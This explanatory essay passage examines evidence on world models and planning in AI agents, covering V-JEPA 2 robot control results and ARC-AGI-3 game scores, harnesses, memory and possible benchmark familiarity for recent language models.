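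The strongest evidence for LeCun's approach comes from robots. V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta described in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how actions change the scene. The robot receives a picture of the goal and compares the predicted results of several sequences of actions. It then carries out the first step of the sequence whose result is closest to the picture. With V-JEPA 2, the robot picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. With Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, it succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and a task with several stages needed a picture for each stage.

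Other world-model programmes provide less evidence about acting. Dreamer 4, like its predecessors, acts from a policy without looking ahead. DeepMind's Genie turns unlabelled video into worlds that respond to a player, but Zhu notes that the actions it learns are still hard to connect to real commands. Zhu also describes Fast-WAM, which is trained to predict both video and actions but performs competitively without predicting future images when it acts. This suggests that learning to predict can matter more than planning with the predictions, as it did for MR.Q.

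V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a model for controlling a robot can be built from little robot data. It leaves open whether a language model can learn a usable model of a new environment. Simple games that no language model has seen test this more directly.

### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a set of such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, without instructions, has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine earlier ideas in harder ways. People with no training can solve every game. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

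The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong human tester needs h actions for a level and the player needs a, the level is worth

min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

in the version of the formula given by *Schema* (2026), which introduces an agent that discovers how such games work by writing programs. A player that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones earn nothing. Reasoning is free, however long it takes, because only moves in the game count as actions. The benchmark therefore rewards players that learn quickly and think before they move, and penalises those that learn by trial and error.

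When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50% after later rescoring. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In one common failure, a model recognised the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. The taxi networks had a similar weakness, since they produced correct turns but had an incoherent map.

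Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. With a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored up to 99.9%.

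| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost | Harness that preserves reasoning: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With more reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model, which made the whole test cheaper. Preserving its reasoning reduced the cost again. Both changes would help a planner that has to rebuild its understanding of a game before each move. The DRC similarly depended on keeping its plans from one step to the next.

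Newer models have appeared since. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site, listed GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 at the end of November. It ranks models by users' votes, which don't show how well the models would play these games.

### Memory, models and the missing mechanism

Experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol help separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of an explicit world model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a resulting score of 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%. That would be almost a fivefold gain, although OpenAI claims only a threefold gain in its title.

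The figures probably come from different games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the unaided model averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games, and 38.3% is almost three times that. The paper also describes a harness in which several copies of the model share a memory and write programs that simulate each game. The copies state a prediction with each batch of moves, and playing the moves tests it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness.

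| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard setting | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old context summarised | 38.3% (probably the public games) |
| Shared memory and programs that simulate the game | 85.1% |

If the middle figure belongs here, better memory accounts for about a third of the total gain. The rest cannot all be credited to the simulated games, because the NVIDIA harness also has its own memory system. In its runs, agents that deliberately consulted this memory more often tended to complete more levels. A fair test would compare the harness with and without the programs, keeping the memory and the spending limit the same.

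The ARC Prize Foundation warns against relying on public games, because they are easier and designers can tailor a harness to them. It tested this with harnesses that researchers had built around three games. In a variant of one public game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Results from the foundation's competition also don't clearly show whether explicit models help. ARC Prize notes in its announcement of an early round of prizes that only one of the three winning agents wrote code, while the other two just picked actions. The team behind the code-writing agent found that hand-made tools made it worse.

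It is also uncertain whether planning was the main obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3, because language models receive the pictures as grids of numbers. The foundation had rejected that explanation on the grounds that Opus 4.6 could solve some games in the same format once it had the right strategy.

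A score does not show which internal mechanism produced it. ARC Prize's staff noticed that Astra described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. This is the most direct sign of a model-based agent in these results, but it rests on what Astra wrote. Nobody has published an experiment that altered the rules Astra wrote to see whether its moves changed.

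Opus 5 shows how a high score on ARC-AGI-3 could come partly from stored knowledge. Its developers trained it after the benchmark's format had become public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that in a puzzle built from common ideas, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It could not have learned them by playing, so it must have recognised a familiar type of puzzle or guessed well. In another game, which combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.
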